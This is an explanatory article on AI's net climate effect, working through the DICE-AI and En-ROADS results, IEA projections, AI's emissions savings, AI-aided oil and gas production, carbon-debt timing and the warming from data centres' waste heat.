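An extra 0.3°C corresponds to about 670 GtCO2, or 15 years of the world's present emissions. That is about a fifth of the 3,200 Gt the world would emit by 2100 if it continued at 43 Gt a year. A 25% boost to output that takes time to arrive therefore adds roughly 20% to the century's emissions. This suggests that in En-ROADS an extra dollar of output emits nearly as much CO2 as any other dollar, though some of the extra warming may come from other gases, such as methane.

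In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Sterman and Turliuk argue that without climate policy, rebound effects could erode or reverse any emissions savings from AI. Studies of those savings often leave rebound out, as *Green and intelligent* (2025) by Nicholas Stern and colleagues does.

### AI in the DICE model

William Nordhaus won a Nobel prize partly for DICE, a small model of the world's economy and climate. It imagines a single planner who decides how much the world consumes, invests and spends on cutting emissions, so that people are as well off as possible over time. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, gave this planner another decision, which is how much to invest in AI. Before any deliberate cuts, emissions in their version, DICE-AI, are:

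emissions = (1 − s) × (a × ordinary capital + b × AI capital)

Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment. Each dollar of capital emits an amount *a* of CO2 in the ordinary economy and *b* in AI, where *b* is higher because data centres use so much energy. AI also saves a share *s* of emissions, up to 10%, by making other activities more efficient. But it raises output by speeding up innovation and automating more work, and a richer economy invests in more equipment of both kinds.

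Ye and colleagues modelled two futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and output per person is 14% higher in 2100 than otherwise. In the other, AI acts like an industrial revolution, and output per person is growing by 4.1% a year in 2100 instead of 1.8%. The comparison column shows a world where AI investment stays at its 2020 share of world output, about 0.3%, rather than a world without AI.

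| | AI investment stays at its 2020 share | AI like past information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GtCO2 emitted in 2100 | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by growth in the rest of the economy | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by AI computing | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by AI | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Warming in 2100, weak climate policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Highest warming after 2100, weak climate policy | 5.4°C | 6.4°C | 6.9°C |

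AI adds 0.1°C by 2100 in one scenario and 0.8°C in the other. The 0.1°C matches MIT Sloan's figure only by coincidence, because it includes faster growth and AI's savings as well as data centres. It is low partly because most of the extra emissions come late in the century. After 2100 the gap between the two worlds widens to 1°C, though governments seem unlikely to keep such weak policies through 5°C of warming.

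In the industrial-revolution future, computing causes about twice as many extra emissions as growth in the rest of the economy. In 2100 it adds 40.4 Gt of CO2, more than the world now emits from fossil fuels. Efficient gas plants would have to generate 11.5 TW to emit that much, more than three times the world's present electricity generation, though the 40.4 Gt also includes emissions from making the equipment. The 0.8°C of warming therefore depends on a build-out several times the size that would cause 0.1°C in 25 years, and on computing still using fairly dirty power at the end of the century.

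Ye and colleagues also calculated how much AI would have to reduce emissions in the rest of the economy to offset its own. It would have to cut the economy's CO2 per dollar of output by about 28% if it acts like past information technology, and by about 90% if it acts like an industrial revolution. They compare the first cut to lowering Cambodia's carbon intensity to that of Greece, and the second to lowering Pakistan's to Sweden's. Both cuts are far larger than the 10% they think AI can achieve.

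The 28% figure fits Ye and colleagues' emissions for 2100, but the 90% figure is harder to explain. Halving that year's emissions would bring them back to 62 Gt, so the 90% figure probably reflects a stricter test, such as cancelling AI's emissions throughout the century.

### What the 0.8°C assumes

In the DICE baseline, the world emits 61.8 Gt in 2100, over 40% more than today. The carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, reaching about $43 in 2100. Actual emissions are now nearly flat and may have peaked, and the IEA's latest outlook projects at least 2.4°C of warming this century, up to a degree below the DICE baseline. *Post-COP 30 Modeling Shows World Is Far Off Track for Climate Goals* reports a higher middle path, which approaches 3°C in 2100. Still, DICE's assumption that emissions rise until the end of the century now looks pessimistic. It also increases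 AI's modeled effect on warming, because extra output causes more emissions in a dirtier economy.

Ye and colleagues also start from too high a figure for AI's own emissions. They assume that AI emitted 220 MtCO2 in 2020, based on estimates of 38 to 330 Mt for all data centres, but AI was then a small part of data centres' work. Even in 2025, AI-focused data centres probably emitted only 65 to 100 Mt from their electricity use.

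The model divides those 220 Mt by $0.95 trillion of AI capital, which gives 0.23 kg of CO2 a year for each dollar. This overstates AI capital's emissions per dollar, because the 220 Mt covers all data centres, not just AI.

Current costs give a rough check on the emissions per dollar that Ye and colleagues use for AI. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $45 billion. If it runs at 70% of capacity on the world's average grid, it emits 2.7 Mt a year, or 0.06 kg per dollar. Converting to 2019 dollars, as they do, and adding emissions from making the hardware raises this to only about 0.1 kg. Ye and colleagues' figure falls over time, at first more than three times as fast as the figure for the rest of the economy. If it fell by 5% a year, it would still be 0.17 kg in 2026, well above this estimate.

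Tying emissions to dollars could also make the estimate too low. If competition halved the price of chips, the same investment would buy twice as many chips, which would use about twice as much electricity.

Ye and colleagues assume that after 2050, AI's carbon intensity falls no faster than the rest of the economy's. That seems unlikely, because data centres run on electricity, which is easier to produce without fossil fuels than steel, cement or jet fuel, and solar power is already growing faster than data-centre demand.

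Ye and colleagues tested their results with 2,000 simulations, varying how fast AI's power gets cleaner, how much AI cuts emissions elsewhere and how much it helps people cope with climate damage. They did not vary the baseline or the 220 Mt, so the true uncertainty is wider than their range. Correcting these assumptions would probably lower the 0.8°C a lot, but without serious climate policy, AI that transformed the economy would still add much more warming than AI that didn't transform it.

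### Why the IEA's estimate is so much smaller

The IEA expects a much smaller effect from faster growth, but it looks ahead only to 2035. Its estimate starts with research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. OECD economists used experiments on how much faster people work with AI to estimate the gains for each industry, then traced the effects of those gains through trade. They found that AI could raise world output in 2035 by 1.3 to 3.8%.

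The IEA then used its energy models for each major economy and found that this growth would raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6% (the report's summary gives 1 to 4%). The low end is roughly as much energy as Britain uses in a year, and the high end roughly as much as Japan uses. Both ends imply that energy demand rises by about 0.7% for each extra 1% of output. In DICE-AI, by contrast, AI that acts like past information technology raises output per person by 14% and the rest of the economy's emissions by 21%, which implies 1.5% more emissions for each extra 1% of output.

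If the extra energy came from today's mix of fuels, it would emit about 0.3 to 1 GtCO2 in 2035. The IEA expects data centres to emit 0.35 Gt that year, so even the cautious estimate supports Sterman's view that economic growth matters at least as much as the data centres. But if AI stopped adding to output after 2035, these extra emissions would warm the planet by only 0.01 to 0.03°C by 2100.

Much of the difference between the IEA's result and the other models therefore comes from the length of time they cover. If AI kept raising output by 1.3 to 3.8% every decade until 2100, the economy would be 10 to 32% larger than without AI. Sterman and Turliuk's 25% is within that range, so unlike the industrial-revolution future, it doesn't require AI to transform the economy. The IEA also cites scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which artificial general intelligence, AI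 that can do whatever people can, makes output grow by 18% a year. At that rate, the economy would double about every four years, and past elasticities would be a poor guide to its energy use.

AI's effect on warming also depends on which industries it expands. The IEA expects AI to help mostly knowledge-intensive services, such as finance, software and professional work, especially in rich countries. These services use little energy per dollar of output. If AI-controlled robots built factories, mines and power stations, as Hadshar and Davidson imagine, much more of the extra output would consist of steel, concrete and machines.

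Most of the remaining difference comes from how much CO2 the rest of the world emits. Suppose that AI's contribution to output grows steadily from nothing today to 25% in 2100, and that the extra output uses the same mix of energy as everything else. The extra emissions and warming then depend on the path the world would otherwise follow:

| Fossil emissions without AI's boost | Extra GtCO2 by 2100, elasticity of 1 | Extra warming, elasticity of 1 | Extra warming, elasticity of 0.7 |
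|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to 62 Gt a year in 2100 | 500 | 0.22°C | 0.16°C |
| Stay at 38 Gt a year | 350 | 0.16°C | 0.11°C |
| Fall steadily to zero in 2100 | 120 | 0.05°C | 0.04°C |
| Fall steadily to zero in 2050 | 12 | 0.006°C | 0.004°C |

The same growth causes about 40 times as much warming on the first path as on the last. The warming in the first row is a little below the En-ROADS result, perhaps because the boost arrives earlier in En-ROADS. The figures in the last two rows may be too low, since a richer world would need more energy and might take longer to reach zero emissions.

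If a tipping threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a 3°C range, the warming in the first row adds about 7 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. The case with a fall to zero in 2100 adds less than 2 points, and the 0.8°C in Ye and colleagues' industrial-revolution scenario would add 27.

### Have rich economies separated growth from emissions?

According to the IEA, energy demand per person in advanced economies peaked in the mid-2000s and has since fallen by 15%, while output per person has risen by a quarter. These economies moved towards services and adopted more efficient technology. Power suppliers also replaced coal with gas, wind and solar, so emissions fell too. Britain has roughly halved its domestic greenhouse gas emissions since 1990, while its economy has grown by about 80%.

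Critics say emissions are falling too slowly, and that some of the decline comes from importing goods made elsewhere. In a 2023 study that counted emissions from imported goods, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found that 11 rich countries had cut their emissions while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019. At those rates, however, the countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%.

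The important question for AI, though, is how much extra growth adds to emissions. Emissions can fall in a growing economy and still be higher than they would have been with less growth. In the IEA's high-growth case, AI boosts growth enough to keep advanced economies' energy demand at today's level in 2035, instead of falling as the IEA otherwise expects.

In emerging and developing economies, rising incomes lead more directly to more cars, air conditioning and factories. The IEA expects energy demand there to grow by about 13% by 2035, or by 16% with the larger AI boost. China and India would get most of the extra output, partly by making goods for richer customers abroad.

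The IEA also points out that richer households and firms might replace old cars, appliances and air conditioners sooner, which would cut energy use. That is plausible, and it is one reason to doubt that elasticities will stay as high as in DICE-AI. But this effect works best where governments already push people towards electric cars and heat pumps.

### What a carbon price would do

Ye and colleagues calculated an optimal carbon tax, at which cutting one more tonne of emissions would cost as much as the damage it avoids. The table also shows the carbon price required in 2050 to keep warming below 2°C in their model.

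| | AI investment stays at its 2020 share | AI like past information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100, weak climate policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Warming in 2100, optimal tax | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Optimal tax in 2050, per tonne | $132 | $105 | $105 |
| Price in 2050 for 2°C, per tonne | $222 | $226 | $677 |

The tax cuts warming by 0.9°C in the industrial-revolution future, which is more than AI adds. But that world still ends up 0.7°C warmer than the world with little AI, and well past the estimated tipping thresholds of both major ice sheets.

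The optimal tax and the optimal warming depend heavily on how much damage the model counts. In DICE, 3°C of warming reduces world output by only 3.1%, including one percentage point for tipping points. Ye and colleagues also assume that AI will help people adapt and could eventually prevent up to 42% of the damage, although they acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for how much it will help. That is why the optimal tax in 2050 is lower with AI than without it. When they assumed that warming slows economic growth year after year, the optimal warming in 2100 fell from 3.3 to 2.0°C in the industrial-revolution future.

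Keeping warming below 2°C in that future would cost about $9.8 trillion in 2050, three times as much as with little AI, but the world would also be much richer. Sterman also thinks the limit can still be met, though with more difficulty, if governments price carbon and support efficiency and renewables.

Cheaper clean technology may not be enough to limit warming without such policies. Sterman used En-ROADS to test what would happen if AI halved the cost of new nuclear plants, and warming hardly changed. The plants replaced a lot of coal and gas, but also wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built.

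Ye and colleagues found that climate policy makes AI a better investment because heavy climate damage would otherwise reduce the returns. In the industrial-revolution future, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 5.1% with weak climate policy and 12.7% with a 2°C limit. These shares are best for a planner who looks after the whole world. A company that burns gas to run its chips bears almost none of the damage, so it has little reason to act on this result on its own.

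A carbon price would give AI companies a reason to use low-carbon power without making AI much more expensive. At $105 a tonne, electricity from an efficient gas plant would cost about $42 more per MWh. For a 1 GW data centre running at 70% of capacity, that is about $260 million a year, compared with around $7 billion for replacing servers and buying power. Few companies would cancel a data centre over a 4% rise in costs, but many would look harder for low-carbon power.

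## Could AI cut more emissions than it causes?

AI could cut several times as much CO2 as data centres emit, but only if whole industries adopt it, and so far few have. The IEA calculates that existing uses of AI could save 1.4 GtCO2 in 2035, and expects data centres to emit 0.35 Gt that year. But AI also makes oil and gas cheaper to produce, which could add 0.5 to 1.8 Gt a year by one estimate.

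### What AI can already do

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment. When they underestimate the wind, they start gas plants they don't need and then tell wind farms to switch off. According to the IEA, an AI model in Chile forecasts up to 15% more accurately than the previous industry standard, so the grid now wastes less wind power.

AI can also shift electricity demand away from hours when the grid is short. One platform controls 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries, and can free up 2 GW at those times. If that kept simple gas turbines off for 500 hours a year, it would save about 0.5 MtCO2, roughly 1/400 of what data centres now emit.

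In buildings that already have an energy management system, better control of heating and air conditioning saves around 10% of the energy they use. Google found that AI cut the energy used for cooling in its own data centres by 40%, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. Where cooling takes a tenth of a site's electricity, that cut saves 4% of the total.

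Heavy industry sees smaller percentage savings. A Brazilian steelmaker uses AI to predict the temperature inside a blast furnace, so operators waste less fuel. In cement, a better fuel mix can improve energy efficiency by more than 2%. But most of cement's CO2 comes from the limestone, so a 2% saving on fuel would avoid only about 20 Mt a year worldwide. In transport, better routes and smoother driving save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's fuel.

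AI can also find methane leaks in satellite images, so that oil and gas companies can repair them sooner.

Avoiding aircraft contrails may offer the largest quick gain. Contrails form in layers of cold, humid air, and some spread into thin cloud that traps heat. Pilots can often avoid these layers by flying a little higher or lower, if they know where the layers are. In 2023, American Airlines pilots flew 70 test flights using Google's AI forecasts. The flights that avoided the layers made 54% fewer contrails and burned 2% more fuel. According to a commentary in Gulf Times, contrails account for about 35% of aviation's climate effect, and airlines could avoid about a sixth of the total effect, which fits the trial's results.

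Contrails last only hours, so avoiding them would lower the temperature by a fixed amount for as long as airlines kept doing it. A 2021 estimate put their heating effect at about 0.06 watts per square metre. Halving that effect would cool the planet by roughly 0.01°C, several times the warming that data centres will cause by 2035. But the estimate is very uncertain, and 70 flights are a small sample for a claim about all aviation.

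AI can also speed up the search for new materials. At an American laboratory, AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations, and one candidate could cut a battery's lithium content by about 70%. Google DeepMind's GNoME proposed more than two million new crystals, but the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of them in 2024 and found little that was both new and useful. Even a promising material needs years of testing and factory building before it replaces any fossil fuel.

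### How large the savings could be

The IEA used the savings from individual projects like these to calculate how much energy whole sectors would save if they adopted them. The total is 13.5 exajoules (about 3,750 TWh) in 2035, which is about as much as Indonesia uses in a year and 3% of what the world's consumers use. On today's mix of fuels, saving that much energy would avoid a little over 1 GtCO2, roughly consistent with the 1.4 Gt in the IEA's earlier Widespread Adoption Case. Neither figure includes inventions that AI might make possible.

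In *Green and intelligent*, Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated a much larger cut of 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year by 2035 from electricity, cars, and meat and dairy alone. They scored low-carbon products on price, appeal and ease of access, and converted each score into a market share based on how earlier technologies spread. They judged how much AI would raise the scores. For example, they assumed AI would make meat substitutes tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap as meat.

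| Source of savings | GtCO2e a year in 2035 | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.8 | AI raises the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20% |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Substitutes win 18–50% of the market, instead of 8–14% |
| Cars | 0.5–0.6 | More people share cars, and electric cars sell faster |

The electricity figure looks too high. If the extra power replaced coal and gas equally, saving 1.8 Gt would take about 2,700 TWh a year, a quarter of what all renewables generated in 2025. AI can add renewable power mostly by recovering what grids now reject, which in most countries is well under a tenth of wind and solar output, though the share is rising. The meat figure is speculative too, since American sales of plant-based meat fell for several years after 2021.

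Stern and colleagues also list two earlier estimates for 2030. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC put the savings at 1 to 2.5 Gt, and Google and the Boston Consulting Group put them at 2.6 to 5.3 Gt, or 5 to 10% of world emissions. Neither study went through peer review or fully disclosed its method, and a company that sells AI took part in each.

All of these totals depend on assumptions about how widely AI will be adopted. People have measured savings in particular buildings, factories and flights, but nobody has measured a saving of hundreds of millions of tonnes. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a review by a clean-energy analyst, examines the evidence behind 154 claims that AI helps the climate, including some from the IEA. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic papers and 36% cited nothing, according to Climate Action Against Disinformation, one of the environmental groups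 that commissioned the review. Joshi found no case in which a consumer system such as ChatGPT had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

A claim with a weak citation may still be true, and the groups that funded the review already opposed the data-centre boom. But the review highlights an important difference between kinds of AI. The systems that run furnaces and forecast wind are mostly small, specialised models, which the IEA says typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large general models driving data-centre growth. The world could therefore get most of the emissions savings without most of that growth.

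Large models may help cut emissions indirectly. Methods developed for chatbots have improved the prediction of material properties, and engineers increasingly use general models to write software and search data. If AI starts to produce major inventions in energy, large models will probably deserve much of the credit. Even then, companies could not justify counting the emissions saved by a wind forecast against those of a chatbot.

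### What stands in the way

When the IEA asked energy companies for the greatest barrier to using AI, they most often named their staff's lack of digital skills. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of AI specialists in utilities, oil, gas and mining was 40% lower than in industries such as finance and education. Other companies pointed to limited knowledge of what AI can do, worries about data protection, and cost.

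AI also needs data, and much of the equipment that uses energy doesn't record any. About 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart, compared with 10 to 15% of gas meters, and just over a quarter of cars have a digital connection. Grid operators often keep their records in old, incompatible systems and hesitate to share them because they fear cyberattacks. Only 10% of the world's electricity use is in places with open-data policies, according to the IEA.

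Incentives can also discourage utilities from using AI. In many countries, regulators let a utility earn a set return on what it builds. The utility then makes more money from a new power line than from software that makes the line unnecessary.

AI that writes and runs software may soon make up for some of the missing skills, but it can't install a billion meters or change how regulators pay utilities. According to the IEA, nothing now under way would ensure widespread adoption, so the total effect could be marginal even in 2035.

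The IEA's 1.4 Gt of cuts equals about 4% of the CO2 the world emits from burning fuel. Industries would need to achieve a quarter of those cuts to cancel the 0.35 Gt that data centres are likely to emit in 2035, which seems possible. Cancelling the effects of faster economic growth would be much harder. Ye and colleagues found that AI would have to cut the economy's CO2 per dollar by 28 to 90% to do so. Sweden, which has an effective carbon tax, took 4 years to make a cut close to the smaller figure and 26 years to make one close to the larger.

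### Cheaper oil and gas

Oil companies use AI for much the same reasons as wind farms do. It helps them read seismic surveys, choose where to drill and predict when pumps will fail. Processing a three-dimensional seismic survey used to take a year and can now take two weeks, according to the Boston Consulting Group. The IET, a British engineering institution, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could cut the cost of drilling new American wells by about 30% and raise the country's recoverable oil by 8 to 20%.

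Holly and Will Alpine left Microsoft and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign, which argues that technology companies are responsible for the extra oil and gas their tools help to produce. In August 2026 they published a peer-reviewed estimate with Nathan Geldner, an independent researcher, and Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University. They used a model of the world economy in which prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. They lowered the production costs of fossil fuels and renewables by various amounts to represent different levels of AI use, and matched the results to the IEA's projections for 2035.

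Cheaper extraction lowers the price of fuel, so people burn more of it and buy less of the alternatives. In the model, this effect outweighed AI's help to renewables and added 0.47 to 1.8 GtCO2 a year. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that, of the 64 scenarios, emissions fell only in those where AI gave fossil fuels no boost. To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as oil and gas. One likely reason is that fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so the same percentage gain affects far more energy there.

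Public Citizen, an American consumer group, reports the campaigners' estimate that the extra emissions are 3.3 to 13.3 times what data centres emit. That implies data centres emit about 140 Mt, but the IEA puts the figure at 180 Mt for 2024, which lowers the ratio to about 3 to 10. If the extra emissions continued for 25 years, they would warm the planet by 0.005 to 0.02°C.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Oil companies already use AI, so it is unrealistic to assume it will give them no advantage. But the model's inputs, like the estimates of savings, rely partly on forecasts of how much AI will help, and those forecasts come from an industry with a record of overpromising. Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra (2026), in *Counting own goals*, reviewed the technical literature and found that few digital technologies had reached maturity in oil and gas after 20 years.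 The consultancy Wood Mackenzie has suggested that AI could help extract 470 billion to 1,000 billion more barrels from existing fields by 2050. Roussilhe and colleagues calculated that this would add 7.8 to 16.6 Gt a year, but called such estimates "unrealistic, or even absurd".

The Alpines' model also leaves out breakthroughs in clean energy, such as fusion or long-lasting storage. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised them, doesn't see how anyone could model these and says "there is a lot of AI dreaming out there". Brian Janous, who once worked with Holly Alpine at Microsoft, expects clean technology to outcompete fossil fuels anyway. If electric cars cut oil demand fast enough, cheaper drilling will matter less. The American Petroleum Institute replied that its industry is producing more energy while reducing emissions. That may be true of leaks and flaring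 at the wells, but most of oil's CO2 comes from customers burning it.

The campaign's best-documented case is a 2019 deal in which Microsoft supplied sensors and cloud software to an ExxonMobil subsidiary in the Permian Basin, a large American oil field. One of the founders wrote in Fortune (2024) that this kind of deal could cause emissions exceeding Microsoft's 2020 annual carbon-removal commitments by more than 600%. Microsoft set out to buy about 1 Mt of removals that year, so the emissions would be around 7 Mt.

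Roussilhe and colleagues arrived at nearly the same figure. Microsoft had said that its tools could help extract 50,000 more barrels a day by 2025, about 5% of the output planned there. Allowing for 15% downtime and 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per barrel:

50,000 × 365 × 0.85 × 0.43 = 6.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year

That equals 43% of the emissions Microsoft reported for 2024. But the 50,000 barrels are what Microsoft promised, and nobody has published a measurement of what the software achieved. Some of the extra oil would replace oil from elsewhere. In a 2014 study of an American pipeline, Lazarus and Peter Erickson estimated that each extra barrel raised world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. At that rate, the deal would add 4 Mt.

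The Enabled Emissions Campaign also claims that two Microsoft projects, with ExxonMobil and Chevron, enabled emissions equal to 334% of Microsoft's own in 2023. That would be over 50 Mt, so the campaign is probably adding up several years of production.

### Cheaper services

AI can raise consumption without helping to produce fossil fuels. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, point to targeted advertising, which persuades people to buy more, and to rebound effects. They think these effects have been neglected because researchers study either AI's footprint or its environmental uses.

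Self-driving cars could raise emissions even if AI makes driving more efficient. Suppose AI cuts the fuel a car uses per kilometre by 7%. If cheap robotaxis lead people to travel 7.5% further by car, the saving disappears. If people travel 20% further, partly because they stop taking the bus, car emissions rise by about 12%. The IEA warns that a shift like this could cancel the savings from AI elsewhere. Electric robotaxis would do much less harm, at least where the grid is clean.

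Past data don't settle whether AI cuts more emissions than it causes. *Artificial intelligence and environmental sustainability* lists studies that found lower emissions where firms or cities used more AI, and others that found higher emissions or no clear effect.

In the mid-2030s, data centres would add an estimated 0.35 Gt of emissions a year, cheaper oil and gas 0.47 to 1.8 Gt, and faster growth, by the IEA's estimates, another 0.3 to 1 Gt. Together that is roughly 1.1 to 3.2 Gt, although the last two overlap. Existing uses of AI would save at most 1.4 Gt. Without new inventions or stronger climate policy, AI would cut more emissions than it causes only if industries adopted it almost everywhere and the harmful effects stayed near the bottom of their ranges.

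### Emissions now, savings later

Sterman and Turliuk argue that AI is creating a "carbon debt" because its emissions are growing today, while most of its emissions savings will take years to arrive. Developers have to get a new technology out of the laboratory, show that it works in pilot projects, raise money, and build factories and supply chains. Even if the savings eventually offset AI's emissions, the extra warming will have done damage in the meantime.

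Suppose that data centres emit 0.35 GtCO2 a year from the start of 2030, and that AI begins to save 1 Gt a year at the start of 2040. By then the debt is 3.5 Gt. After that, it shrinks by 0.65 Gt a year, so the savings repay it after another 5.4 years, in 2045. In general:

years to repay = yearly emissions × delay ÷ (yearly savings − yearly emissions)

| Emissions a year from 2030 | Savings a year | Largest debt | Extra warming at that point | Debt repaid |
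|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 Gt | 1 Gt from 2040 | 3.5 Gt | 0.0016°C | 2045 |
| 0.35 Gt | Rising steadily to 1 Gt between 2040 and 2050 | 4.1 Gt | 0.0019°C | 2053 |
| 0.35 Gt | 1 Gt from 2050 | 7 Gt | 0.0032°C | 2060 |
| 0.35 Gt | 0.5 Gt from 2040 | 3.5 Gt | 0.0016°C | 2063 |
| 0.85 Gt, counting faster growth or cheaper oil | 1 Gt from 2040 | 8.5 Gt | 0.0038°C | 2096 |

The repayment date depends mostly on the gap between savings and emissions. Adding half a gigatonne of emissions from growth or cheaper oil pushes repayment back by half a century, and if emissions equal savings, the debt never shrinks. The delay could also be shorter than ten years, since it applies mainly to inventions, and the software for running buildings and power grids is already on sale.

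If AI's early emissions pushed the climate past a tipping threshold before 2045, later emissions savings might not fully undo the harm, because a collapsing ice sheet wouldn't recover when the savings arrived. But the chance that those early emissions cause a crossing is small, about 1 in 1,900 for a threshold somewhere in a 3°C range.

The effect also depends on when the world stops warming. If the planet is still warming in 2045, as it would be on its present path, it will cross the threshold anyway, about three weeks earlier because of the debt. By 2100, AI's savings would exceed its early emissions by 35 Gt, leaving the planet 0.016°C cooler and cutting the chance of crossing a threshold by about half a percentage point.

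If warming instead peaks around 2040, just below a threshold, AI's emissions could push it past that threshold, and the emissions AI saves would come too late to lower the peak. Even then, a system probably wouldn't tip from being a thousandth of a degree past its threshold for a few years. The danger would be greater if AI's total emissions exceeded its total savings until the 2090s, because that would keep the temperature higher for decades.

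Other damage doesn't depend on crossing a threshold. Sterman points out in Walsh's article that sea levels won't drop when emissions fall, and that burned forests and lost crops won't reappear. On the figures in the first row of the table, the damage would be real but too small to measure.

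## Would AI's waste heat warm the planet even if its power were carbon-free?

AI's waste heat would warm the planet, but very little. If nuclear plants supplied all of AI's electricity, AI would have to use about 22 TW, six times what the world's power stations now generate, for its heat to cause 0.1°C of warming. Running 2.5 TW of AI on gas for 25 years would cause the same warming through its CO2, while running it on nuclear power would cause about 0.01°C through its heat.

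AI can't avoid producing heat, and some researchers still argue that this waste heat is the real limit on AI. Two of them said in 2026 that the planet has 6.5 years left, but almost all the heat in their calculation comes from greenhouse gases.

### Which power sources add heat

A chip computes by moving electric charge through billions of tiny switches, and the resistance of the circuits turns the electricity into heat. Every kilowatt-hour a server uses becomes a kilowatt-hour of heat in the air or water that cools it. The fans and pumps that carry this heat away also turn their own electricity into heat.

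Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum set by Landauer's principle. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), the best chips typically release about 100,000 times as much. Engineers therefore have a lot of room to cut the heat per calculation, but chips that draw a gigawatt of power release a gigawatt of heat however many calculations they do.

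This heat warms the planet only if the energy would not have warmed it anyway. Coal, gas, uranium and the hydrogen that fusion reactors would use all hold energy that would stay stored if nobody used it. Power stations also release heat while generating electricity. A typical nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest into the air, a river or the sea, so each gigawatt of nuclear electricity adds about 3 GW of heat in total.

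Solar power beamed down from satellites would also add heat, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Chaisson (2014) calculated in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* that beaming down extra sunlight equal to 4% of what the planet now absorbs would warm it by 3°C. A data centre in orbit would radiate its heat into space instead.

Wind turbines and hydroelectric dams add almost no heat to the planet. Their energy comes from the sun, which drives the wind and lifts the water that feeds the rivers, and friction would turn that energy into heat even without the turbines.

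Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they are often darker than the surface they cover, so they absorb some light that would have gone back to space. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the extra heat:

extra heat = sunlight the panels absorb × (ground's reflectivity − panels' reflectivity) ÷ (1 − panels' reflectivity)

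If solar panels that reflect 10% of sunlight cover grass that reflects 20%, they absorb an extra 10% of the sunlight. They turn about 20% of the sunlight into electricity, so each watt of electricity adds half a watt of heat. On pale desert that reflects 35%, each watt adds 1.25 watts. These figures are slightly too high because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the light that the ground reflected.

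| Power source | Heat added by 1 TW of electricity | Electricity needed for 0.1°C |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 3 TW | 22 TW |
| Gas, counting only the heat | 2 TW | 33 TW |
| Solar panels on pale desert | 1.25 TW | 53 TW |
| Solar power beamed from orbit | at least 1 TW | at most 66 TW |
| Solar panels on grass | 0.5 TW | 130 TW |
| Wind, or solar panels on dark roofs | almost none | no practical limit |

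### How much heat it takes to warm the planet by 0.1°C

The last column of the table is based on the Earth's surface area of 510 million square kilometres, over which one terawatt (TW) of heat adds about 0.002 watts per square metre. People use about 20 TW of energy in all, including fuel for transport, heating and industry, which comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The CO2 that people have added to the air traps about 2.3 watts per square metre, nearly 60 times as much.

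According to the IPCC's 2021 assessment, doubling the CO2 in the air adds about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C. If waste heat warms the planet as effectively as CO2, 0.1°C of warming takes a thirtieth of 3.9, or 0.13 watts per square metre. Over the whole Earth, that is 66 TW, a little over three times all the energy people now use.

The IPCC's likely range for the warming from a doubling of CO2 is 2.5 to 4°C, which puts the answer between 50 and 80 TW. The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so only about 60% of the warming would appear within several decades.

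Even the largest AI scenarios fall short of this. In the industrial-revolution scenario that Ye and colleagues modelled, AI emits as much CO2 in 2100 as 11.5 TW of gas power would. If nuclear plants supplied that power instead, their waste heat would eventually warm the planet by about 0.05°C.

The rest of the economy could reach 66 TW without AI. If the world's energy use grew by 2% a year until 2100 and none of the growth came from wind or ground-based solar power, people would release about 68 TW more heat than they do now.

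### Why CO2 matters more than the heat of the fire

A gas plant warms the planet with both its heat and its CO2. The CO2 builds up in the atmosphere, but the heat escapes to space fairly quickly. The warming from the heat therefore stops growing if the plant's output stays the same, and fades after the plant closes.

In *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (2015), Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira compared the heat released by burning fossil fuel with the heat trapped by the resulting CO2. They found that within two months, the CO2 traps more heat than the burning released. Over its whole time in the air, it traps more than 100,000 times as much. They also calculated that the heat from all the world's fossil fuel burning was 1.71% of the heating from the CO2 that past burning had left in the air.

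The CO2 from a continuously running power station starts to warm the planet more than the station's heat does after 95 days for coal, 124 for oil and 161 for gas, according to Carnegie Science's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months*. For a gas plant today, the standard formula for CO2's heating effect suggests about eight months, partly because the air now holds more CO2.

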